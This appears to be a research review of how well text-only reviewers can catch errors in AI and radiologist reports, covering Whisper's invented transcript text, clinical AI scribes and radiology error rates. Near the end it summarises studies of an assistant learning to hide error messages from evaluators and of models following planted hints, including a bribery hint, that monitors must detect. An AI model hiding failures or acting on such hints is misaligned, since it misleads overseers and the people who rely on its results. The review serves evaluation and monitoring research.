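The best single model scored 65.3% for reasoning and 74.0% for accuracy. The best agent, which could use more than 40 audio tools and query the recording again when unsure, scored 69.8% and 76.9%. Because wrong answers score zero, the reasoning score partly measures accuracy. Dividing the reasoning score by accuracy gives the average reasoning score for correct answers alone, which is 88% for the single model and 91% for the agent. More than half of the agent's lead in reasoning therefore came from answering more questions correctly.

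GPT-4o did not need the audio to grade the traces, because the criteria already described what people had heard. This is practical for a fixed test, but a monitor reading a new trace has no such description. The grading was also fairly coarse. GPT-4o's scores agreed with people's rankings on 17 of 50 pairs of traces, disagreed on 2 and were tied on the other 31.

*Beyond Accuracy: ARIA-Rubrics for Evaluating Audio Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to grade a model's reasoning about audio without human-written reasoning. The model lists the sounds it hears, interprets them, reasons and then answers. Its score is the average of six measures. The first uses a separate model, trained to match sounds with descriptions, to measure how well each listed sound fits the recording. The other five work from text and check things like whether each step has any content, follows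 from the one before, and makes the correct answer more predictable.

Of the six measures compared across nine models and two benchmarks, the one that used the recording had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.56, and the only statistically significant one. All six combined reached 0.67. The comparison is tentative, partly because the paper gives two sizes for the human study, 45 annotators and 450 traces in one place and 9 annotators and 90 traces in another.

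One of the paper's examples shows that the first measure can miss a perceptual error. The question was which region a speaker's pronunciation suggested, and the answer was India. One model wrote that the accent was Indian and gave little further reasoning. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that the speech had no regional accent and chose the United States. Its description of the accent was a perceptual error, although Li and colleagues present its trace as better reasoning that failed because the model lacked knowledge. The first measure checks the sounds a model lists, such as "male voice", and that list can be correct even when the model misdescribes the accent.

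The researchers also disagree about how a model should respond when its reasoning is altered. Li and colleagues planted false reasoning in models' traces and took it as a good sign when models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, resisted it and returned to the audio. Mousavi and colleagues counted the same model's reasoning as faithful when altering it changed the answer, so a model could hardly do well on both tests.

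There is less evidence on audio models than on image models. Asadi and colleagues included frontier models in their tests with missing images, while Mousavi and colleagues used silence to test two open models from 2025. Most audio results come from multiple-choice questions, which provide little evidence about whether a sentence in the middle of a trace is accurate. Uppaal and colleagues graded every perception sentence about pictures, but the nearest audio equivalent here checks only a list of sounds. Claims about tone and timing are the hardest to confirm from a transcript, and researchers have tested them especially little inside reasoning traces.

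### Words that nobody said

Researchers have studied transcript errors more. Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in 2023 and found invented phrases or sentences in 187 (1.4%) of the transcripts. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed most of that correctly, then added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they introduced things such as violence, false relationships or made-up illnesses.

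The recordings came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, and from a comparison group. Inventions were more common in recordings with a larger share of time without a voice, which is typical of people with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues found the inventions by transcribing each recording twice, because invented words usually changed between runs while real words stayed much the same. They then checked the suspect passages by hand. This test takes little work, but it requires the recording.

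Later studies tested recordings with no speech at all, for which the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips, often stock subtitle phrases. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same model on a different set of clips, reduced to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activations. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer speech recognisers produced text for 25% to 29% of noise files, compared with 4.5% for a system trained to recognise when the signal was too uncertain. These figures are much higher than Koenecke and colleagues' 1.4% because most of a normal recording contains speech.

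Such inventions can also enter a reasoning trace as evidence. *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering* (2026) describes one entry in the audio reasoning challenge, a system that used Whisper large-v3 as one of its tools. A reviewer of such a trace may mistake an invented quotation from the transcript for something a person said.

### AI-written clinical notes

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records a visit and drafts the medical note. Burke and Schellmann's October 2024 Associated Press article, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, describes a Whisper-based scribe from the company Nabla. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. The tool erased the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". William Saunders,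 a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Recent studies have measured errors in the finished notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians checked 356 draft notes from their own visits in mid-2024.

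| Error reported by the physician | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Contained something invented | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the visit by mistake | 9.3% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a statement that a patient had diabetes. Most drafts were good, and 68% had no reported problem that affected their score. But the physicians judged from memory, so the figures leave out any errors they didn't notice.

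The Auditor General of Ontario reported worse results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The tests ran two simulated visits through AI scribes from 20 approved vendors, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that all 20 had at least one problem, more than half included incorrect medical information, and 45% invented something. CP24 (2026) reports that most recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. These figures are shares of vendors, so a scribe with an error in one of its two notes counts the same as one with errors in both.

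The scribes have probably improved since. The C.D. Howe Institute describes the results as applying to tools in use up to summer 2025, and a consultant, Will Falk, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the evaluation was several years old. In a more recent simulation, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that received video as well as sound got 2% of 2,160 details in medication histories wrong. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and doctors' notes. The AI notes scored slightly higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6) but slightly lower on accuracy.

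Some mistakes are obvious from the text, even without the recording. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a report from a Dutch-language clinic, describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). A wrong dose of a plausible drug is much harder to notice.

### What a clinician can check and a later reviewer cannot

The main safeguard is the doctor who was in the room. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check a note before adding it to the patient's record. A doctor can usually remember which drug they prescribed, whether they examined the patient's chest and what they advised. They also saw things no audio recording contains, such as a rash or a limp.

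Memory is less reliable for a patient's exact words, a date mentioned in passing, or a symptom that seemed unimportant. In the Davis pilot, half the quality checks took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. In separate data on 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure does not show how many went unread.

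A doctor checking a note from memory also can't catch an error that was already in what they heard. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), an interpreter made 20 deliberate errors during staged visits. Of the 10 errors that misreported the patient's words, one AI scribe carried 8 into the note and another carried all 10. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same wrong version, so the note would match their memory. Someone who spoke the language could find the errors by listening to the recording.

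How long that remains possible depends on the provider. The retention periods below for UCLA Health and Microsoft come from Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* The others come from UCSF Health's patient information, Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?*, Commure's *Data retention policy* and Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*.

| Provider | How long it keeps the audio |
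|---|---|
| Heidi | Never keeps it |
| UCLA Health | 14 days |
| UCSF Health | Up to 30 days |
| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Up to 90 days |
| Commure Scribe | 6 years |
| Athelas | Until a limit set by the clinic, or indefinitely if it sets none |

Privacy and legal risk are two reasons to delete recordings early. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer, warns that keeping too much AI material creates its own litigation risk.

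Suppose a patient complains six months after a visit that the note wrongly records that they stopped taking their tablets in March. By then, most of these providers no longer have the recording, and often not the transcript either. An investigator can compare the note with pharmacy records, test results and notes from other visits. If the patient collected a new supply in April, the note looks doubtful, though this doesn't prove they took the tablets. The investigator can also ask the doctor, who may by now remember the visit mainly from the note. If only the transcript survives, the investigator can check whether the scribe summarised it correctly, but not whether the patient said the words in it.

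## How errors get into radiology reports

Radiology departments usually keep their images, so researchers can go back to them and work out where a report went wrong, which isn't possible for an investigator whose recording has been deleted. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, notes that digital archives have almost ended the loss of old images. Most other specialties can't revisit a doctor's work so easily, and they have published less about their errors.

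Suppose a chest X-ray shows a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. To report it correctly, a radiologist has to look at the right place, notice the nodule, decide that it matters, work out what it might be and put all of this into words, and any of these steps can fail.

### Missing a finding

In the 1970s Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. When a radiologist missed a nodule, the recording showed whether their gaze had come near it and for how long. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the cut-off for "near" as 2.8 degrees, a little more than the width of a thumb at arm's length.

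| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never came near the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Stayed near it for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision error | Stayed near it for longer, but the radiologist did not report it | About 45% |

Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar shares in various other studies. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the looser claim that researchers have traditionally considered the three types about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung.

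In nearly half of these misses, the radiologist probably noticed something and dismissed it. A long gaze is only indirect evidence of what someone was thinking, but Wu and Wolfe describe a later experiment that gives this interpretation some support. In it, radiologists benefited from being shown where their own gaze had lingered. The cut-offs are also rough, because people can see a nodule without looking straight at it, although in one experiment with very brief exposures they detected only half as many when the nodule was 5 degrees from the centre of their gaze.

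Asking the radiologist where they looked may not help. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed ordinary scenes for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else might have looked. If radiologists' memories are similar, one who writes "the lungs are clear" can't reliably say whether they examined every part of the lungs. Experts also skip areas on purpose. In a study of chest CT, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, and that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

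Radiologists can also miss an abnormality they look straight at. In one experiment, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a CT scan that 24 radiologists were searching for nodules. Twenty did not report it, although 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Wu and Wolfe regard most of these misses as recognition errors. They also mention several radiologists' objection that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that a nodule is possible.

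### Misinterpreting a finding or writing it down wrongly

A radiologist can also report a finding but misinterpret it. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a woman coughing up blood whose radiologist mistook a calcified nodule at the top of her lung for a bulging artery. The mistake happened to help her, because the urgent referral it prompted led doctors to the blood vessels that were bleeding.

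Radiologists usually call a missed finding a perceptual error and a misinterpreted one a cognitive or interpretive error. The standard estimate is that 60–80% of errors are perceptual and 20–40% cognitive. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, trace the 60–80% figure to two earlier studies of missed findings. They note that hospitals do not track radiologists' eyes, so "perceptual" covers every omission, including decision errors, in which the radiologist saw the finding and dismissed it. If 45% of all omissions were decision errors, as in Kundel and Nodine's nodule study, failures to see would make up only 33–44% of all errors. Nobody knows whether that 45% share holds for other kinds of finding, but the usual split is better understood as one between omissions and misinterpretations.

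The remaining errors occur between the diagnosis and the signed report. Brady warns that a radiologist who is interrupted may forget to report something they have already found. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* did not show such an effect, but it tested novices searching CT scans for nodules. They missed an average of 1.82 nodules per lung when interrupted and 1.89 when not, a difference well within chance.

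Most radiologists now dictate to speech recognition software, which introduces more errors than human typists did. Brady's department issued a report on a big-toe X-ray containing the phrase "mild metatarsus penis various", presumably a garbling of *metatarsus primus varus*, a deformity of the foot. Radiologists also confuse left and right or record the wrong measurement. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) call such slips common and warn that confusing left and right can lead to serious medical errors, but they leave these slips out of their review, *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*.

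### Why published error rates range from 3% to 30%

Brady cites an average error rate of 3–5% in daily practice and about 30% in retrospective studies. The higher figure goes back to Leo Henry Garland, who found in 1949 that experienced radiologists missed important findings in about 30% of chest X-rays that showed disease, according to RSNA's *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*. Much of the gap arises because Garland's figure covers only X-rays that showed disease. Zhang and colleagues put the error rate at about 30% for abnormal images but 3.5–4.5% for all images, since most images in this kind of calculation are normal and easier to read correctly.

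The overall rate depends on three numbers:

error rate = p × m + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 are abnormal. The radiologist misses the problem in 30% of the abnormal X-rays and wrongly calls 1% of the normal ones abnormal. That makes 30 misses and 9 false alarms, an error rate of 3.9%. On a test set containing only the abnormal X-rays, the same radiologist would have an error rate of 30%.

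But the denominator may not explain the whole gap. If half the X-rays were abnormal, this radiologist would be wrong 15.5% of the time. A hospital with many sick patients and a recorded error rate of 4% may therefore have easier cases than the test sets, or it may be missing some of its errors. Researchers know the answers for the cases in test sets, often from a biopsy. In daily practice, an error is counted only if someone notices it, and Brady acknowledges that some serious errors are never discovered.

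The same distinction matters to a doctor reading a report that describes a chest X-ray as normal. In the first example, 921 of the 1,000 reports would be normal and 30 of those, or about 3%, would be wrong. If half the X-rays were abnormal, about 23% of the normal reports would be wrong, even though the radiologist's skill and the wording of the reports would be the same.

Hindsight can also inflate the rate. In one study that Brady lists, reviewers examined earlier mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know about the diagnosis and in 75% when they did. The first figure is the fairer estimate of what the original radiologist could have seen. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images, which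 implies that the rest are not visible even in hindsight.

Some studies measure *discrepancies*, which are differences between two readings, whichever is right, instead of errors. Onder and colleagues describe a boy with breathing difficulties whose CT scan showed many small, hazy nodules. One radiologist thought the boy's lungs were reacting to his pigeons, and another suspected a rare disease of the lung's veins. The report mentioned both possibilities. Counting this disagreement as an error would be misleading, because both radiologists had good reasons.

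Even experienced radiologists often disagree with each other and with their own earlier reports. Brady cites a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without knowing what the first reports said. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. A radiologist who gives two incompatible readings of the same scan must be wrong at least once, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which reading is wrong.

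The rate also depends on how serious a disagreement must be for researchers to count it. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 urgent CT and MRI scans that trainees had reported overnight. Consultants found some discrepancy in 14.5% of them, one that would alter the patient's care in 5.6%, and a major one in 1.8%.

### Kim and Mansfield's classification

The most widely used list of error types comes from *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014). Kim and Mansfield collected 656 examinations from July 2002 to January 2010 in which a radiologist's error had delayed the diagnosis. Two radiologists reviewed each case and sorted the errors into 12 types. *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the total as 1,269 errors, but AuntMinnie's news report on the 2014 study, *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent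 exams*, gives 1,279. Just over half of the original misses were on plain X-rays and about a third were on CT scans.

Later reviews give two different sets of percentages for this study. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) puts under-reading at 42%, while *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 82%. The two figures are compatible if the first is a share of errors and the second a share of examinations, because there were nearly two errors per examination. The percentages for the other error types fit the same pattern.

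The last column in this table is an inference from Kim and Mansfield's definitions, because they did not ask whether each type of error could be detected from the report.

| Type | What went wrong | Share of errors | Share of examinations | Sign in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist missed a visible finding | 42% | 82% | No |
| Satisfaction of search | They found one abnormality and missed another | 22% | 44% | No |
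| Faulty reasoning | They gave an abnormality the wrong cause | 9% | 17% | Sometimes |
| Location | They missed something outside the area of interest | 7% | 14% | No |
| Satisfaction of report | They trusted an earlier report too much | 6% | 12% | No |
| Prior examination | They did not consult earlier images or reports | 5% | 11% | Sometimes |
| Lack of knowledge | They saw a finding but did not know what it was | 3% | 6% | Sometimes |
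| Technique | The examination could not show the finding properly | 2% | 4% | Sometimes |
| History | They had wrong or incomplete information about the patient | 2% | 3% | Sometimes |
| Complacency | They made too much of a finding, causing a false alarm | 1% | 2% | Sometimes |
| Complication | A procedure harmed the patient | Under 1% | 1% | Not a reporting error |
| Poor communication | A correct finding did not reach the doctor | Under 0.1% | About 0% | Sometimes |

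In *Research and Classification of Errors*, a lecture for the training company Medality, the radiologist Michael Bruno explains that radiologists who have found one abnormality have about a 40% chance of missing a second. The one they miss is sometimes the more obvious of the two. This error is called "satisfaction of search", which misleadingly suggests that radiologists stop looking after the first finding. Bruno says eye tracking shows that they keep looking.

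Waite and colleagues classed 84% of the errors as missed findings. Half of these were under-reading, and the other half had a more specific explanation, such as location. The 84% is above the usual 60–80%, probably because of how Kim and Mansfield chose their cases. A delayed diagnosis normally begins with a missed finding, whereas a false alarm is more likely to lead to unnecessary tests. The 1% for complacency is therefore a poor measure of how often radiologists raise false alarms. The collection was also unsystematic, since according to Bruno the team added cases to the file whenever they became aware of them.

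### Which errors leave a sign in the text

The types marked "No" account for 77% of the errors. If a radiologist overlooks the 9 mm nodule, the report may read "The lungs are clear", just as a correct report on a healthy patient would. A doctor with only the report could not tell whether the radiologist never looked at the nodule or looked at it for two seconds and took it for a blood vessel, though an eye tracker could distinguish the two.

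Slips in writing are often easier to detect. If the radiologist reports a nodule in the right upper lobe in the findings but in the left in the impression, at least one is wrong. Proofreading software can flag the conflict, but it cannot tell from the report alone which side is correct. If the radiologist wrongly writes "left" both times, there is no conflict to flag. Similarly, "a 9 cm nodule" is suspicious because radiologists call anything over 3 cm a mass, but "a 6 mm nodule" would look normal even if the measurement were wrong.

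Kim and Mansfield's classification has no separate category for a wrong side or measurement, and Onder and colleagues count typing errors as poor communication. Cases of delayed diagnosis would include few of these slips, so the 77% should not be taken as the share of all reporting mistakes that leave no sign.

Errors of interpretation fall in between, because the radiologist has described the finding and a knowledgeable reader may be able to reconsider what it means. Onder and colleagues describe a 27-year-old woman with abdominal discomfort. Her CT report correctly listed fluid around both lungs and other typical signs of a failing heart, but included no interpretation. Six hours later she became short of breath, and further tests found a severely narrowed heart valve. A doctor with the right knowledge could have recognised the problem from the report.

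Other errors are discovered only when someone compares the report with another source. In a second case from the same paper, a radiologist attributed changes in a 75-year-old woman's lungs to cancer and radiotherapy. Her doctor replied that she had never had either. The radiologist looked at the scan again and concluded that the cause was long exposure to smoke from burning wood or similar fuel. The original report was coherent, and nothing in it would have alerted a reader who didn't know her history.

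Background information may give a reader reason to question a report without showing whether the report is wrong. Bruno shows an X-ray requested for a "swallowed coin" on which an experienced children's radiologist twice missed the coin. A reader of the report, which described the X-ray as normal, might ask where the coin had gone, but the child could already have passed it or might never have swallowed it.

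A report can accurately describe the wrong patient. If both patients are the same age and sex and have healthy lungs, nothing in the text will reveal the mix-up. Wang and Wolman (2015), in *Significant number of wrong-patient errors in radiology reports*, summarise a review of more than 1.7 million examinations that looked for such errors.

### Omissions by people and inventions by models

People searching for nodules can miss far more than they falsely report. In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, novice readers found 70% of the nodules, missing nearly two per lung, and raised fewer than one false alarm per ten lungs. A radiologist's false alarm usually starts from something visible, such as overlapping shadows that look like a nodule. AI models also miss findings, but the mirage experiments showed that they can also describe things that have no basis in the image.

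The contrast comes partly from what researchers count. Kim and Mansfield collected delayed diagnoses, which are mostly omissions. Uppaal and colleagues graded the sentences models wrote, so a model would not be penalised for failing to mention a tumour. The tests also differ, since researchers studying mirages withheld the image and no radiologist in these studies had to report on a missing X-ray.

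People's tendency to omit findings also depends on the task. Brady cites a false-positive rate of up to 61% for screening mammography, which is probably the share of women recalled at least once over many years of screening. Radiologists accept more false alarms in screening so they miss fewer cancers. A fair comparison would give radiologists and models the same images and count both what they left out and what they added.

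## What a reviewer can detect from the text alone

In one maths problem, two straight lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the task is to find angle 2. The answer is 130° if the angles are adjacent and 50° if they are opposite, which only the diagram shows. One of the models that Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, wrote that the angles were adjacent, subtracted 50 from 180 and answered 130°. In the diagram, they are opposite. A reviewer with only the text could not have detected this error, because the rule and the subtraction are both correct.

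### Why coherent text cannot settle what the image showed

The problem shown by the four histories behind the nodule trace applies to any perceptual claim. A reviewer who sees only the text has to give the same verdict whenever the text is the same. If two different images can lead a model to write the same text, and the text is true of only one of them, that verdict is wrong in one of the two cases, however clever or careful the reviewer is. This argument depends on the text being the same in both cases. Models sometimes write differently when they are wrong, but the crossing lines show that they don't always, and some models describe missing X-rays in the same form as real ones.

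A reviewer can still estimate how likely a claim is. For the sentence "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe", the estimate follows Bayes' rule:

odds of a nodule after reading = odds before reading × P(sentence | nodule) ÷ P(sentence | no nodule)

Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays show such a nodule, and the model writes a sentence like this for 80% of those and 2% of the rest. The chance that the nodule is real is then about 68%. If the model writes it for 10% of the rest instead, the chance falls to about 30%, although the sentence is the same. Somebody has to measure those percentages by comparing the model's earlier output with the X-rays, because a reviewer can't get them from the trace, however closely they read it.

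*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a mathematical version of this problem in training by human feedback, where people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. In the paper, *s* is what happened and *O(s)* is what the evaluator observes. If several values of *s* give the same *O(s)*, the evaluator has to rely on a belief about which is likelier, and training favours whatever looks best under that belief.

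In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. An evaluator who assumes that no error messages means success will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, so the assistant learns to hide errors. Similarly, if evaluators who see only the text find "a 9 mm nodule" more convincing than "a possible nodule", a model trained on their ratings could learn to sound precise whether or not the X-ray supports it.

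Lang and colleagues also consider a case they call unrealistic, in which an evaluator knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Training on that evaluator's feedback would work as intended even if the evaluator observed nothing, because they could work out how well the model does on average. But even this evaluator would know only how often the model is right about nodules, not whether it is right about a particular patient.

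### What the text can reveal

Some errors create contradictions within the text. Most of the examples below come from *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that proofread radiology reports.

| Sign in the text | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The findings call the brain tissue normal, but the impression suggests possible damage from poor blood supply | Which statement is wrong |
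| Impossible value | A measurement is in metres instead of millimetres | Whether the number itself is right |
| Conflict with records | A CT report on a male patient describes a uterus | Whether one sentence is wrong or the whole report belongs to someone else |
| Conclusion that the findings do not support | The findings describe a large lung mass, but the impression advises only observation | Whether the mass exists |

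A conclusion can also go further than the stated findings. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to choose the time of day in a photo. It answered "noon", citing the shadows and a clock on a building, but the right answer was "afternoon". Three existing methods of scoring an explanation from its text gave this one between 0.88 and 1.00 out of 1. A careful reader could still notice that the model mentioned a clock without giving the time on it.

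The researchers turned this kind of gap into a score. They hid any mention of the answer options in the explanation, then used another model to estimate how strongly the remaining text supported each option:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all the answers

The noon explanation supported "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. Calculating this doesn't require the photo.

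He and colleagues tested the score on three models' answers to 500 questions from each of three collections. On everyday photos with multiple-choice questions, correct answers scored 0.258 higher than wrong ones on average. The difference was 0.101 on university-level questions, and there was almost no difference (−0.001) on photos that blind people had taken and asked about. Checking whether an explanation rules out the alternatives can therefore be useful, but it may not work on a new kind of question. Two of the three older text-only scores, for how informative and how plausible an explanation was, barely separated right answers from wrong ones on any of the collections.

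The researchers also had a model check each visual detail in the explanation against the image. When they multiplied the result by the contrastiveness score and showed it to people who could not see the image, those people became 11.1 percentage points better at judging whether an answer was right. That gain depended partly on a checker that could see the image. *INSIGHT* (2025), which describes a system for explaining flaws in AI-generated pictures, also adds an image check, because its first stage scores how well an explanation is written, and a well-written explanation can describe a flaw that the picture does not contain.

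### Proofreading radiology reports without the images

Two studies from 2026 measured how many real errors language models can find in radiology reports from the text alone. Li and colleagues used 1,170 errors that a Beijing hospital had recorded between 2021 and 2024 during routine work and peer review. The errors came from 900 reports, and the researchers added 300 reports without errors. Radiography, ultrasound, CT and MRI each supplied a quarter of the total.

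Seven models read every report twice, first with a plain instruction to list the errors and then with a six-step procedure called "RadCoT". The steps were to check, in order, the anatomy, the measurements, the agreement between sections, the match between findings and impression, the completeness of the report, and the terminology.

To count as a success, a model had to flag the right sentence or one next to it and name the right type of error. The researchers measured precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of errors that the model found), and combined them:

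F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Type of error | Number | F1, plain instruction | F1, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing or grammar | 180 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Wrong or inconsistent number | 190 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Omission or insertion | 260 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Wrong interpretation | 310 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Findings and impression disagree | 230 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Interpretation errors were the hardest to detect. Even with the six steps, the models missed about a quarter of the complex ones. Catching many of those required knowledge of diagnostic criteria that the report did not contain. GPT-4o did best overall, with 94% precision and 92% recall.

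Those figures come from a collection in which three out of four reports contained an error. To estimate what would happen in a hospital with fewer errors, Li and colleagues assumed a checker that flags 75% of the reports with errors and wrongly flags 9% of the others. If 2% of reports contain errors, then out of every 1,000 reports it would flag 15 of the 20 with errors and 88 of the 980 without. About one flag in seven would be correct. In the study's own mix of reports, about 96% of the same checker's flags would be correct. A monitor that performs well on a test set full of errors could produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

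In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with 4,480 reports that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had revised. They excluded disputed cases, reports revised because of a misdiagnosis, and reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the image again. This left 1,363 reports with 1,551 errors, all made in routine work and mostly in CT reports.

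They tested eight models on 1,263 of these reports. They then compared the two best models with human readers on the other 100, mixed with 100 error-free reports. They ran a further test on 200 English reports, after inserting errors into half of them. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest detection rate on all three tests.

| Errors that DeepSeek-R1 detected | Main test, real errors | Smaller test, real errors | English reports, inserted errors |
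|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 89% | 78% | 67% |
| Addition | 81% | 53% | 84% |
| Wrong meaning | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong location | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Other | 94% | 92% | 100% |
| All errors | 89% | 83% | 94% |
| False alarms on correct reports | Not tested | 3% | 5% |

The 83% is probably a better guide than the 89%, because the researchers refined their instructions on 100 reports from the main test. Even the 83% may overstate DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, because it was one of the models that suggested possible errors while the researchers were preparing the data. A senior radiologist, however, made the final decision about each one.

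The 94% for inserted errors doesn't show that the model reads English reports better. Omissions made up 10% of the inserted errors but 39% of the real ones in the main test, and the researchers had inserted many more errors of the kinds the model found easily. The real errors it missed included standard "normal" phrases that a radiologist had left in from a template, which often look like correct findings.

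The human readers also had only the text. Senior radiologists found 78% of the errors and junior radiologists 80%, rates not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's. Doctors from other specialties found 66%. People without medical training found 38% and raised false alarms on 17% of the correct reports. A text-only reviewer therefore needs to know the subject, but the senior radiologists' longer experience with images gave them no advantage over junior radiologists at proofreading.

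Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well find more errors. But better models would not help with the errors that Zhou and colleagues excluded, or with an overlooked nodule that leaves no sign in the report. Li and colleagues state this limit, which also affects their 300 "error-free" reports. Two senior radiologists confirmed that the text of those reports had no errors, so a coherent report that missed a nodule could have been among them.

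### Detecting whether an answer came from the image

Proofreading can find conflicts in a text, but a monitor may also want to know whether the model used the image at all. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this with their misleading hints. Each of the 436 maths problems was entirely inside a picture, so if text determined the answer, that text was almost certainly the hint.

Besides the remark about a Stanford professor, one hint presented the wrong answer as the user's own opinion. A third told the model that it had bribed a staff member for the exam solution and could decide whether to use it. A fourth implied that a wrong answer would earn a reward. The researchers collected ten responses to each problem with the hint and ten without it, and calculated:

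total effect = P(hinted answer | hint present) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

If a model chooses the hinted answer in four of ten responses with the hint and one of ten without it, the total effect is 0.3. Every hint except the reward hint consistently had an effect, and the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's. The researchers think the reward hint was weak because it did not state an answer directly.

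#### Two questions for the monitor

The researchers gave their monitor two tasks. In one, it knew about a hint and had to detect the hint's influence. In the other, which did not mention a hint, it had to decide whether the model had relied mainly on the image or on text.

They graded both tasks with a monitorability score, which combines two rates. Sensitivity here is the share of hint-influenced answers that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. The score is the square of the two rates' geometric mean, which is the same as their product:

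monitorability score = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that tosses a coin has sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, so it scores 0.25. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags every answer scores 0 because its specificity is zero.

The score also includes an adjustment based on the total effect, because a model sometimes chooses the hinted answer for other reasons. In the example with four hinted answers out of ten, the hint accounts for about three. The fourth might have occurred anyway, so failing to flag it should not lower the monitor's score.

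The monitor did better on the image-or-text question for the two Qwen2.5-VL models, which had no special training in reasoning, but for the two Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which were trained to reason at length, it did better when it was told about the hint.

One of the paper's examples shows why the models without reasoning training were easier to catch with the second question. The bribery hint pointed to 90°. Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that 55° was not an option, and chose 90° anyway. The monitor that had been told about the hint looked for a mention of it, found none, and concluded that the model had ignored the hint. The other monitor noticed that the answer did not follow from the calculation and concluded that the model had not based its answer on the image.

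Sánchez Villegas and colleagues describe this as detecting inconsistencies between the reasoning and the image. But the decisive conflict here was between two parts of the text, so a reviewer without the diagram could also have found it.

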